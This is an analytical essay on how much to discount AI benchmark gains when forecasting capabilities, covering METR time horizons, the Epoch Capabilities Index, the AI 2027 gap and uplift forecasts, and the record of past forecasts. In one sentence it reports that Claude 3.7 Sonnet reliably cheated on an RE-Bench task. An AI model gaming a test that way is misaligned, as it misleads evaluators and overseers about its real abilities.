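Leaked tasks could also distort the trend. Of the 35 task families that Witkin could identify in METR's original suite, 11 had public solutions and another 10 were public but their solutions were not. Using only the fully private tasks and the very short ones gives a doubling time of roughly eight months, close to the original seven but with large error bars. Then removing the very short tasks and the eight-hour research tasks leaves too little data to be useful, and the 80% interval for reaching month-long tasks runs from early 2026 to mid-2047.

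The leading models had already passed the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found below 30 minutes by early 2025, so it did not cause the rapid growth of 2026 either.

Even good measurements of past progress don't determine a forecast. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, four statistical models fit METR's results equally well but give very different forecasts.

### Training on whatever a program can grade

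The best reason to expect the gap to grow is the way developers now train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a good result. This works best when a program can check the result, as it can in much of mathematics and programming. Benchmark designers also favour these tasks because a program can check the answers.

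The METR note concludes that gradable tasks will tend to overstate real-world performance unless evaluators make them more realistic than the developers' own training exercises, which is hard. *How to game the METR plot* adds that METR's task topics are public. Most of the tasks between roughly 1.5 and 3.5 hours long were cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems, and OpenAI had openly aimed its Codex models at both skills. The post argues that the graph measures the skills developers are working on hardest, but it does not accuse companies of training for the graph.

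The post separately claims that the fitted curve produces the exponential trend. A METR employee replied that other curves also produce an exponential trend, because METR's task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rise roughly in a straight line. This answers the statistical objection but not the objection about training.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides some evidence for the training explanation. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability, then tested how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index. The best fit used one line for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and another for other models. The line for reasoning models rose two to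 three times as fast.

All three measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working machine learning code without outside tools. Recent training has not concentrated on that kind of work. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

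This would explain why a trend discount might begin in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. If these models sped up progress only on gradable tasks, other work might still be improving at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. That assumption produces the 42-month forecast.

The speed-up was gradual, however. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. ryan_greenblatt had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only about 2 hours 17 minutes. Training on gradable tasks evidently did not quickly inflate the measure.

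METR's November 2026 update included tasks that need judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations and rating philosophical arguments. METR's researchers scored the evaluations that models designed and considered none of them useful, and the models rated arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

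Poor results on a single date show that a gap exists, but not that it is growing. A count of zero useful evaluations also leaves out near misses. Kinniment and colleagues reported that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. To justify discounting the trend, METR would need to test successive models on such tasks and find slower progress than on its gradable tasks.

### The merge study's trend

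The merge study did follow successive models. METR found that the share of patches maintainers would accept, adjusted for how often they accepted human work, rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. The standard error was 5.5, so the 95% interval runs from about 1 point a year faster to 20 points a year slower. METR calls this weak evidence.

The result depends heavily on GPT-5, whose weaker code lowered the end of the maintainers' trend. When METR kept only models that had led the benchmark at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The result also varied by project. For Sphinx, maintainers' acceptance rose 21.4 points a year more slowly than the score, but for scikit-learn it rose 12.1 points a year faster.

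Even if the 9.6-point difference were exact, it would not show that the conversion factor was falling. A straight line through the five models' pass counts rises by about 28 points a year. If the share that maintainers accepted were always 58% of the share that passed the tests, it would rise by about 16 points a year, or 12 points more slowly. The measured difference is smaller than that, so a constant conversion factor is enough to explain it.

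The same constant factor shortens time horizons more as the test score rises. With a factor of 0.39, the unadjusted average, and a logistic curve with a slope of 1, applying the maintainers' standard shortens the horizon 3.3-fold when the test score is 32%, 5.6-fold when it is 66% and 32-fold when it is 95%. METR's own horizon estimates under the two standards differ by factors of about 2, 5, 9 and 7 for the four Anthropic models, from oldest to newest. Those estimates are rough, but they suggest that the gap grew somewhat between the first model and the later ones.

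Forecasters therefore have to choose a scale before asking whether the gap is growing. The merge study supports a constant discount when forecasting how many patches maintainers will accept. When forecasting time horizons, a discount measured on an old, weak model is probably too small for a newer model that passes nearly every test.

### Records from inside companies

Forecasters can avoid this problem by directly extending data from real work. The unaided success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% in seven months. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, that is 1.5 doublings of the time horizon, or one every 4.6 months. With a slope of 0.7, it is one every 3.2 months.

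METR's 3.6 months lies between the two. OpenAI's agents had horizons roughly ten times shorter at work than public models had on METR's tasks, but they seem to have improved about as fast. A level discount assumes this pattern, but the evidence for it here comes from only two dates at one company.

Naam reaches the opposite conclusion from data on tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. OpenAI's horizon at that success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's results predicted. For September 1, Naam estimates a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

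The choice of model accounts for much of that ratio, which falls from 133 to 33 when Naam compares OpenAI's figure with the benchmark-based estimate for the same model. At 3.6 months per doubling, a constant 33-fold gap delays a forecast by 18 months, and a constant 133-fold gap delays it by 25. The period from June to October covers barely more than one doubling, which is too short to establish a different trend.

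Impossible tasks, one of the objections Naam discusses, could hold down an 80% horizon for reasons unrelated to ability. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible as described, whatever their length. An agent would then have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but only 59% of them to reach 50%. The 80% horizon could stay at a few minutes while the agent became much better at the possible tasks.

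The company records justify a large discount to the level of capability forecast for work that nobody supervises closely, but not yet a slower trend as the central forecast. A forecaster could reasonably include a slower scenario with a seven-month doubling time, which remains plausible for work that programs can't grade.

### When scores understate progress

Some errors call for a correction in the other direction. One is saturation, which flattened the scores on SWE-bench Verified in early 2026.

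On METR's suite, saturation mainly makes the estimates imprecise. The dataset Cotra examined had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, so the suite could barely have measured how much better a later model was. Agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, including a C compiler, that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but they went well beyond what Opus 4.6's measured horizon of about 12 hours suggested.

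Weak elicitation also lowers scores. GPT-5 scored 25.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a tight budget and 41.8% in the main results. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, that difference corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. A forecaster who used the lower score would date GPT-5's ability about 3.6 months too late at the current rate of doubling.

If evaluators hold back every model equally, the error changes the measured level of capability but not its trend. The right $k$ is then below 1, and the formula moves the milestone earlier. Measured progress understates real progress if evaluators keep an old setup while newer models could use better tools, and overstates it if they improve the setup only for the newest models. Rerunning a few older models in the new setup shows which has happened.

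A fixed budget can distort the trend even when the setup never changes, because long tasks cost more to attempt. Suppose an agent spends $1 for each hour a task would take a human, and the test stops every attempt at $2. One model can do one-hour tasks, and its successor a year later can do eight-hour tasks. The true horizon has doubled three times, but the budget caps the measured horizon at two hours, which is only one doubling. The measured doubling time is therefore 12 months, when the true one is four.

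Evaluators can check for this by raising the budget until scores stop improving. A company that would never pay more than $2 for a task should still use the capped score, since it reflects the performance the company would get.

Time horizons may also understate ability on very long projects. Cotra points out that people usually split a year's work into pieces and share them out. Agents that could reliably finish 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by dividing the work among themselves, before their time horizons double several more times. Cotra doubts that this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

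## Building the correction into a forecast

Forecasters can build the correction into their method, as well as applying a level or trend discount to a measured benchmark trend. They can pool many benchmarks so that one faulty test matters less, or start from one benchmark and add time for each ability it leaves out. They can also replace test scores with a measure of real work, such as uplift, or use judgement to shift or widen the forecast to allow for errors they haven't found. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has tried all of these and published its figures, so outsiders can see how much each choice changes the forecast.

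### Pooling many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general ability, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Different models have taken different tests, so a simple average of their scores would be unfair. Epoch AI instead uses a method from education that compares students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation for the score that model $m$ should get on benchmark $b$:

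$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's ability (its index value), and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and the machine learning benchmark WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. If a model's ability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. A 47-point gain on ARC-AGI therefore reflects the same improvement in ability as a 20-point gain on WeirdML.

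Epoch AI's software searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once. It uses only the scores, so release dates and training budgets can't influence the result. The equation depends on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and difficulty wouldn't change the expected scores. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

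*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted an early version of the index to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It made a forecast by extending a line through the models that had led at their release. It also derived a formula for converting the index into METR's time horizons, which put the growth in the leading models' horizons at about 7.6-fold a year.

Pooling benchmarks into an index made the conversion more reliable. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified alone predicted horizons worse than a constant guess. But small errors in the index still produce large errors in the predicted horizon. An error of 0.1 units on the paper's scale, less than GPT-5's 0.14-unit lead over OpenAI's earlier o3, changes the predicted horizon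 by about 45%.

Pooling benchmarks limits the effect of a fault in any one of them. If a model has memorised the answers to one of 40 equally weighted benchmarks and scores 20 points too high on it, its index value rises by only about half a point. If a benchmark's grader is too generous to every model, the fit treats the benchmark as easier and doesn't change its estimates of the models' abilities. Ho and colleagues could also use the fit to see that Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified and worse on an image benchmark, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

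The index can't remove a bias that all the benchmarks share. Suppose a developer's training raises model $m$'s apparent ability by $\gamma_m$ on every benchmark without making it any better at real work. The expected score is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m + \gamma_m - D_b)}}$$

The scores now depend on $C_m + \gamma_m$, and no number of benchmarks can separate real ability, $C_m$, from the bias, $\gamma_m$. If real ability grows by 10 points a year and $\gamma$ by 5, the index grows by 15. Adding more benchmarks with the same bias would narrow the margin of error around that wrong figure. If $\gamma$ is the same for every model, the trend is correct.

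Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that the index may overestimate some models because developers can optimise for benchmarks. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which limits the effect of developers publishing only their best scores. These practices don't help if developers train their models on the kinds of task that benchmarks favour.

The choice of benchmarks matters too. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions and answers stayed the same.

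For the same reason, Lewis warns against treating the index and METR's time horizons as independent evidence. Both showed progress speeding up in 2024, but a flaw common to both measures could explain that. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' test for accelerations usually detected a real doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

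METR ran into the problem of shared bias when it assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included every developer's models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Both explanations concern the difference between a model's score and its ability, so a forecaster can't tell from the index which is right and needs outside evidence, such as a conversion factor from human review or a record of real work.

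### Adding time for what a benchmark leaves out

The *AI 2027* forecasters tried to estimate the missing abilities one by one. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". By their definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Forecasters from FutureSearch made their own estimates with the same method.

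Lifland and Jurkovic started from RE-Bench, METR's set of realistic AI research tasks, such as making a piece of model code run faster. They used five of its seven tasks, leaving out one because a model could do well by luck given many attempts, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. People who worked for eight hours had a median score of 0.66, and the best AI result at the time was about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what the best person could achieve.

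The method has three steps:

1. Estimate when AI will saturate RE-Bench.
2. List the abilities that the real job needs and RE-Bench doesn't test, and estimate how many months of progress each would take at the 2024 pace.
3. Add up the months, then shorten the total to allow for AI speeding up its own development and for companies having better models than they have released.

Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the months can be added without counting the same progress twice. These were the median estimates:

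| Missing ability | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops: work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Required cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
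| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only a guide, because the simulations drew each gap from a skewed range and let AI speed up research along the way. Lifland assumed, at the median, that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast. Algorithms account for half of overall progress in the model, so the overall pace would be nearly five times that of 2024 by the time such a coder arrived. The resulting median dates were December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and January 2032 for FutureSearch.

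Schwarz, writing for FutureSearch, calls feedback loops the biggest disagreement. RE-Bench gives agents a program that scores their work whenever they ask. AI agents used it 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts used it 3.4 times, so the agents may depend on feedback that real projects don't offer. Schwarz also argues that if a task takes people six months, researchers will need about that long to produce or check training examples of it. This argument is weaker if models can learn from shorter parts of such projects.

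Jurkovic's estimate shows how much the result depends on the method of guessing. Allowing an agent many scored attempts was worth 4 to 8 months of progress, which Jurkovic took to be about a third of the gap. That put the full gap at 12 to 24 months. Jurkovic expected models to have closed half of it by then, leaving 6 to 12 months, but then widened the range to 0.5 to 18 months, partly because training on easily checked tasks might carry over to other work.

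The simulation used a lognormal distribution, whose median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range. The median was therefore 3 months, but a low end of 2 months would have made it 6. Jurkovic's extra uncertainty about the low end moved the central estimate below the entire range of the original calculation.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar gap, which its author underestimated. The author expected time horizons on easily and cheaply checked software tasks to be about 4 times those on METR's suite, but they were about 20 times as long. Horizons on AI companies' internal tasks seemed to be a half to a third as long as on METR's suite, and that gap was not growing quickly. A forecaster who had measured progress on the easily checked tasks would have needed to add far more time to their forecast than the author first thought.

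In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. Among other things, titotal objected that Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores but had chosen its upper limit, 2.0, themselves. When titotal estimated the limit from the data instead, the curve levelled off near the scores that AI had already reached. A curve with a limit of 1.4 would never reach 1.5. The simulation drew saturation dates not from the fitted curve but from ranges that the forecasters had set by judgement, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

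Another objection concerned the growth of time horizons, which determined the first gap in the table. Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

$$4.5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}$$

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. This matters less here, where the curve only has to reach month-long tasks, than in the group's simpler model, which relied on time horizons alone.

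The model also fitted the past poorly. When titotal ran the model's equation for research speed backwards, it implied that AI progress in early 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up progress in algorithms by only 3% to 30%. Nobody could test the gap estimates this way because they concerned technology that did not yet exist.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*, accepted several of these points and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that RE-Bench might not belong in the model and was partly a leftover from a version written before METR published its time horizons. But they defended their upper limit, because reference solutions already scored 1.0, so a curve that stopped at 0.5 made no sense. They also argued that a forecast should include important factors even without data on them.

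They were right about the upper limit, and leaving out a gap amounts to assuming it is zero, which nobody in the dispute believed. Running a simulation thousands of times helps show which guesses matter, but they are still guesses. Replacing Lifland's estimate for feedback loops with FutureSearch's would add a year at the 2024 pace, whereas the disagreement about connected projects hardly matters. Changes to the equations can matter as much. A revision in May 2025 moved Lifland's median from December 2028 to March 2030, mostly because it changed how the model treated diminishing returns and other inputs, not because of new AI results.

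Other critics objected that people are bad at guessing what a job requires, so new gaps appear once AI has closed the old ones. Lifland replied that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal, but agreed that history gave reason for caution, since people once thought mastering chess would require general intelligence.

The last row of the table is meant to cover such surprises. To see how many it allows for, suppose the known gaps take $G$ months, and closing any gap reveals new ones that take a fraction $r$ as long. The total is

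$$G + rG + r^2G + \dots = \frac{G}{1-r}$$

Lifland's known gaps add up to 37 months and the total is 42.5, so $r$ is 13%. FutureSearch's figures imply an $r$ of about 20%. If each gap instead revealed another gap half as long, Lifland's total would be 74 months, almost the same as FutureSearch's. Most of the disagreement between the two forecasts could therefore come from how many surprises each one allows for.

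### Extrapolating uplift and revenue

A forecaster can avoid listing gaps by extrapolating something that already includes them. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead did this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) to predict an "automated coder". They define this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Lifland and Jurkovic had previously used METR's time horizons to forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, but nobody knew how long a horizon such an AI would need. In 2025, Lifland's median estimate of the required horizon was 10 years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months. At the 4.5-month doubling time they both used, the difference between their medians alone shifted the forecast by about 29 months.

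The required uplift is easier to estimate. Let $U$ be uplift in coding. An uplift of 1 means that AI saves no time, so the benefit is $U - 1$, and the simplest version of the method assumes that this benefit doubles every $D$ months. If uplift is $U_0$ today and the milestone requires $U^*$, the wait is

$$t = D \log_2 \frac{U^* - 1}{U_0 - 1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. These give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, for a forecast of May 2028.

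Changing one figure at a time shows which estimates matter most:

| Change to Kokotajlo's figures | Wait |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 months |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 months |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Required uplift is 32 | 25 months |

The required uplift matters least. The group's full model gives 32 in the median case, and using that figure instead of 20 adds less than four months.

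The uncertainty about today's uplift is much more serious. Kokotajlo treated the uplift of 1.04 from METR's developer trial as roughly a lower bound, since people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. When Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift in April 2026, the geometric mean of their answers was 4. Kokotajlo also considered a private estimate of 1.7 for research work as a whole.

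The doubling time came mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The benefit, which is uplift minus 1, had grown 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, and so had doubled every two months. But Anthropic's newest model was well above the company's long-term trend, so those seven months contained more progress than usual. Correcting for this gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly in deference to other researchers who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

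Staff at an AI company may well exaggerate how much its product helps them, but a constant exaggeration hardly affects the doubling time. If they always report three times the true benefit, reported benefits of 0.25 and 3 are really 0.083 and 1. The true benefit still grew 12-fold, so the doubling time is unchanged. Only today's uplift needs correcting, from 4 to 2, which adds about 8 months to the forecast if the benefit doubles every 5 months.

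Exaggeration that grows over time is much more damaging. If the first survey was accurate and the second reported three times the true benefit, the benefit grew only from 0.25 to 1. It therefore doubled twice in seven months rather than 3.6 times, so the uncorrected doubling time of two months should be 3.5 months.

Even a constant exaggeration causes some error if it applies to total uplift rather than to the benefit. If staff always overstate uplift by 10%, the true figures are 1.14 and 3.64, and the doubling time is 1.6 months instead of two. Most of this error comes from the early figure, because even a small mistake is large compared with a benefit of 0.25.

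People may increasingly exaggerate how much time AI saves them. As they give more work to AI, they do less by hand and have less to compare it with. They may also start projects they would never have attempted without AI, then count all the hours those projects would have taken as time saved. METR's developer trials had already shown that people judge their own speed-up poorly.

A forecaster shouldn't apply a conversion factor from human review to an uplift figure, because the figure already accounts for time spent repairing patches. The main objection to extrapolating uplift is that the trend may not continue as far as the forecast requires. An uplift of 2 means work takes half its former time, and an uplift of 20 means it takes 5%. If a tenth of the work always stayed at human speed, uplift could never exceed 10.

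The full model avoids this limit by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. Halstead suggests that the trend might slow before then if the models' judgement and alignment improve more slowly than their technical skill and eventually hold back everything else.

The group also extrapolated revenue, which companies can measure far more precisely than uplift. The leading AI developer's annual revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is currently growing by 15 points a year, which implies that revenue will grow about tenfold a year. Steady inflation of benchmark scores cancels out, because the same inflated points appear in both figures. Only a change in how fast scores inflate would distort the forecast.

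But revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. The forecast uses a current growth rate of five to seven times a year instead of ten, on the expectation that growth will slow. No one knows how much revenue would correspond to an automated coder. If it were 20 times today's revenue, the wait would be 16 months at tenfold annual growth and 20 months at sixfold.

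Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the authors chose many of the inputs by judgement and acknowledged that they might have favoured their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing inputs for the full model.

### Adjusting for unknown errors

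Forecasters rarely accept their own model's date. They know that it may contain mistakes or leave out something important, so they move the date, widen the range or do both. The *AI 2027* forecasters all moved their April 2025 dates later:

| Forecaster | Model's median | Final median |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | December 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | January 2032 | November 2033 |

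In August 2026, Lifland thought 2030 looked closer to the truth than December 2028 and again moved the new model's date later. This adjustment was smaller because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. Lifland also suspected that a shortage of suitable training data would slow progress more than the model assumed.

Adjustments of a year or two are no larger than the AI Futures Project's ordinary revisions. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

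Halstead instead adjusted the model's probabilities, which were 70% for an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought these were too confident and reduced them to 60% and 80%. That is equivalent to putting 80% weight on the model's forecast and 20% on an alternative forecast with a 20% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. Spelling out the alternative makes the adjustment easier to criticise, because readers can ask why progress would be so much slower if the model were wrong.

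Widening a forecast's range, unlike lengthening the forecast, can raise the chance of early arrival. Suppose a model gives a lognormal distribution for the wait until a milestone, with a median of 24 months and a 68% range of 12 to 48 months. The chance of arrival within a year is 16%. If the forecaster widens the range to 6 to 96 months, the median stays at 24, but that chance rises to 31%. A government preparing for early arrival should therefore worry more when it trusts the model less, unless it has reason to think the model's errors mostly make its dates too early.

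Judgement can correct errors that no equation covers, but outsiders can't check it, and forecasters can easily count the same problem twice. Lifland's 2025 model already included 5.5 months for unforeseen gaps, and Lifland then moved the result later, partly because of unknown factors. Some of that second adjustment had a separate purpose, since the final forecast also covered politics and the economy. The authors later admitted they had not been consistent about including those factors, and some had assumed no government would slow AI down. Since August 2026, their forecasts have all assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

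A record of past errors is a better basis for an adjustment than general doubt. If events in an earlier forecast have happened at three-quarters of the predicted pace, the forecaster can divide the remaining time by 0.75, so that 12 predicted months become 16. Kokotajlo compared real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario in this way and moved the new model's date one month earlier as a result.

### The November 2026 revision

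The group replaced its August forecasts within three months, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly due to AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

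The authors now focused on a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They tried several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
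| Extrapolate skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Keep only the August model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

All the authors now expect this milestone in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo's simple uplift calculation gave May 2028 for the automated coder, which only has to replace software engineers.

Instead of adjusting a date by judgement, a forecaster can use the last method in the table, which is to run the model thousands of times with different inputs and discard every run that doesn't match the new measurement. But if the model had given that measurement a very low chance, less than 4% in this case, the remaining runs are unusual in other ways too. Most of them put AI at about the level of a typical human researcher at choosing what to study by September 2026. When the group also required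 the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

The revision also reintroduces shared bias, because METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks and draws partly on Anthropic's version of the benchmark index. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, in line with METR's guess, a doubling gives the group's figure of 1.7. But the factor of 1.4 that METR found using every developer's models gives only 1.3, barely above the 1.2 that the group used for May.

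METR also interviewed staff and studied internal records, so its conclusion doesn't rest on the index alone. But Anthropic's redactions prevent outside forecasters from checking how much of the acceleration extends beyond tasks that resemble benchmarks.

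## How the forecasts have fared

Only forecasts of real-world results, such as revenue, jobs or the speed of research, can test whether a discount on benchmark gains is right. Someone who predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified could be correct whether or not the score is a good guide to programming work.

People who disagree about how much to discount benchmark gains may still predict similar scores. AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Those who expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that forecasters may give a late date because they expect slow benchmark progress, or because they think benchmarks show little about real work.

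### Forecasts of scores

Early forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly too low. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasts of four benchmark scores for June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters predicted 12.7%, but the result was 50.3%, which they had not expected until 2025. On MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Their forecast was too high on only one benchmark, which tested whether models could recognise images altered to fool them.

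The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament in 2022, with subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. Three of the questions were about AI benchmark scores by 2025, and a fourth was about whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then. Across these four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. For the gold-medal result, which AI achieved in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The superforecasters' good record in fields such as politics and economics evidently did not carry over to AI.

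By 2025, forecasters were doing better. These are the median forecasts from the AI Digest survey, with starting scores that include OpenAI's o3 model, announced while the survey was open:

| Benchmark | Start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
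| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. On Cybench, forecasters expected the score to rise 27 points, but it rose 47. Some had assumed that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result was reported as 66.3%, but a later correction to 72.6% doubled the forecast's error.

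Respondents overestimated scores only on SWE-bench Verified, and several of them argued that developers were tuning their models to the test. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had held scores down, because it estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks had faults and models had together solved 87% of the problems. But OpenAI's later audit implies that a model attempting the problems fairly could score at most about 84%, which is below the respondents' forecast of 88%.

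A statistical method gave almost the same forecast. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting scores. Two predicted a model's score directly from its release date or training compute. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, then converted it into a score with an S-shaped curve. This measure was either a single number summarising many benchmarks or a rating based on which of two models' answers people preferred.

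The researchers tested each method on 38 existing models by fitting it to the older ones and predicting the scores of the newer ones. The typical error was 12.5 percentage points when they predicted scores from release dates alone, 9.5 points when they used the preference rating as an intermediate step, and 8.2 points when they used the benchmark summary instead.

Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026. The best score was 80.9%, about six points lower, which is less than the method's typical error. They predicted only 54% for agents with a simple setup, and the difference is due to elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the researchers' simple tools and 62.2% with the best public setup, so a forecaster who didn't specify the setup could have been off by about 30 points even with a perfect trend line.

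### Radiologists and driverless cars

The best-known failures came from people who discounted too little. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected deep learning to outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. But in 2025 The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

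Even a correct forecast about image analysis would not have been enough to predict how many radiologists hospitals would need. Suppose reading images takes 40% of a radiologist's day and AI takes over all of it. A hospital could then handle the same number of patients with 60% of its radiologists. But if faster reading led doctors to order two-thirds more scans, and the radiologists' other work grew in proportion, the hospital would need as many radiologists as before.

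Forecasts for driverless cars were too early. In December 2015, Elon Musk expected Tesla to achieve complete autonomy in about two years. In 2016, Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for 2021, and Lyft's president, John Zimmer, expected self-driving cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years. Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022.

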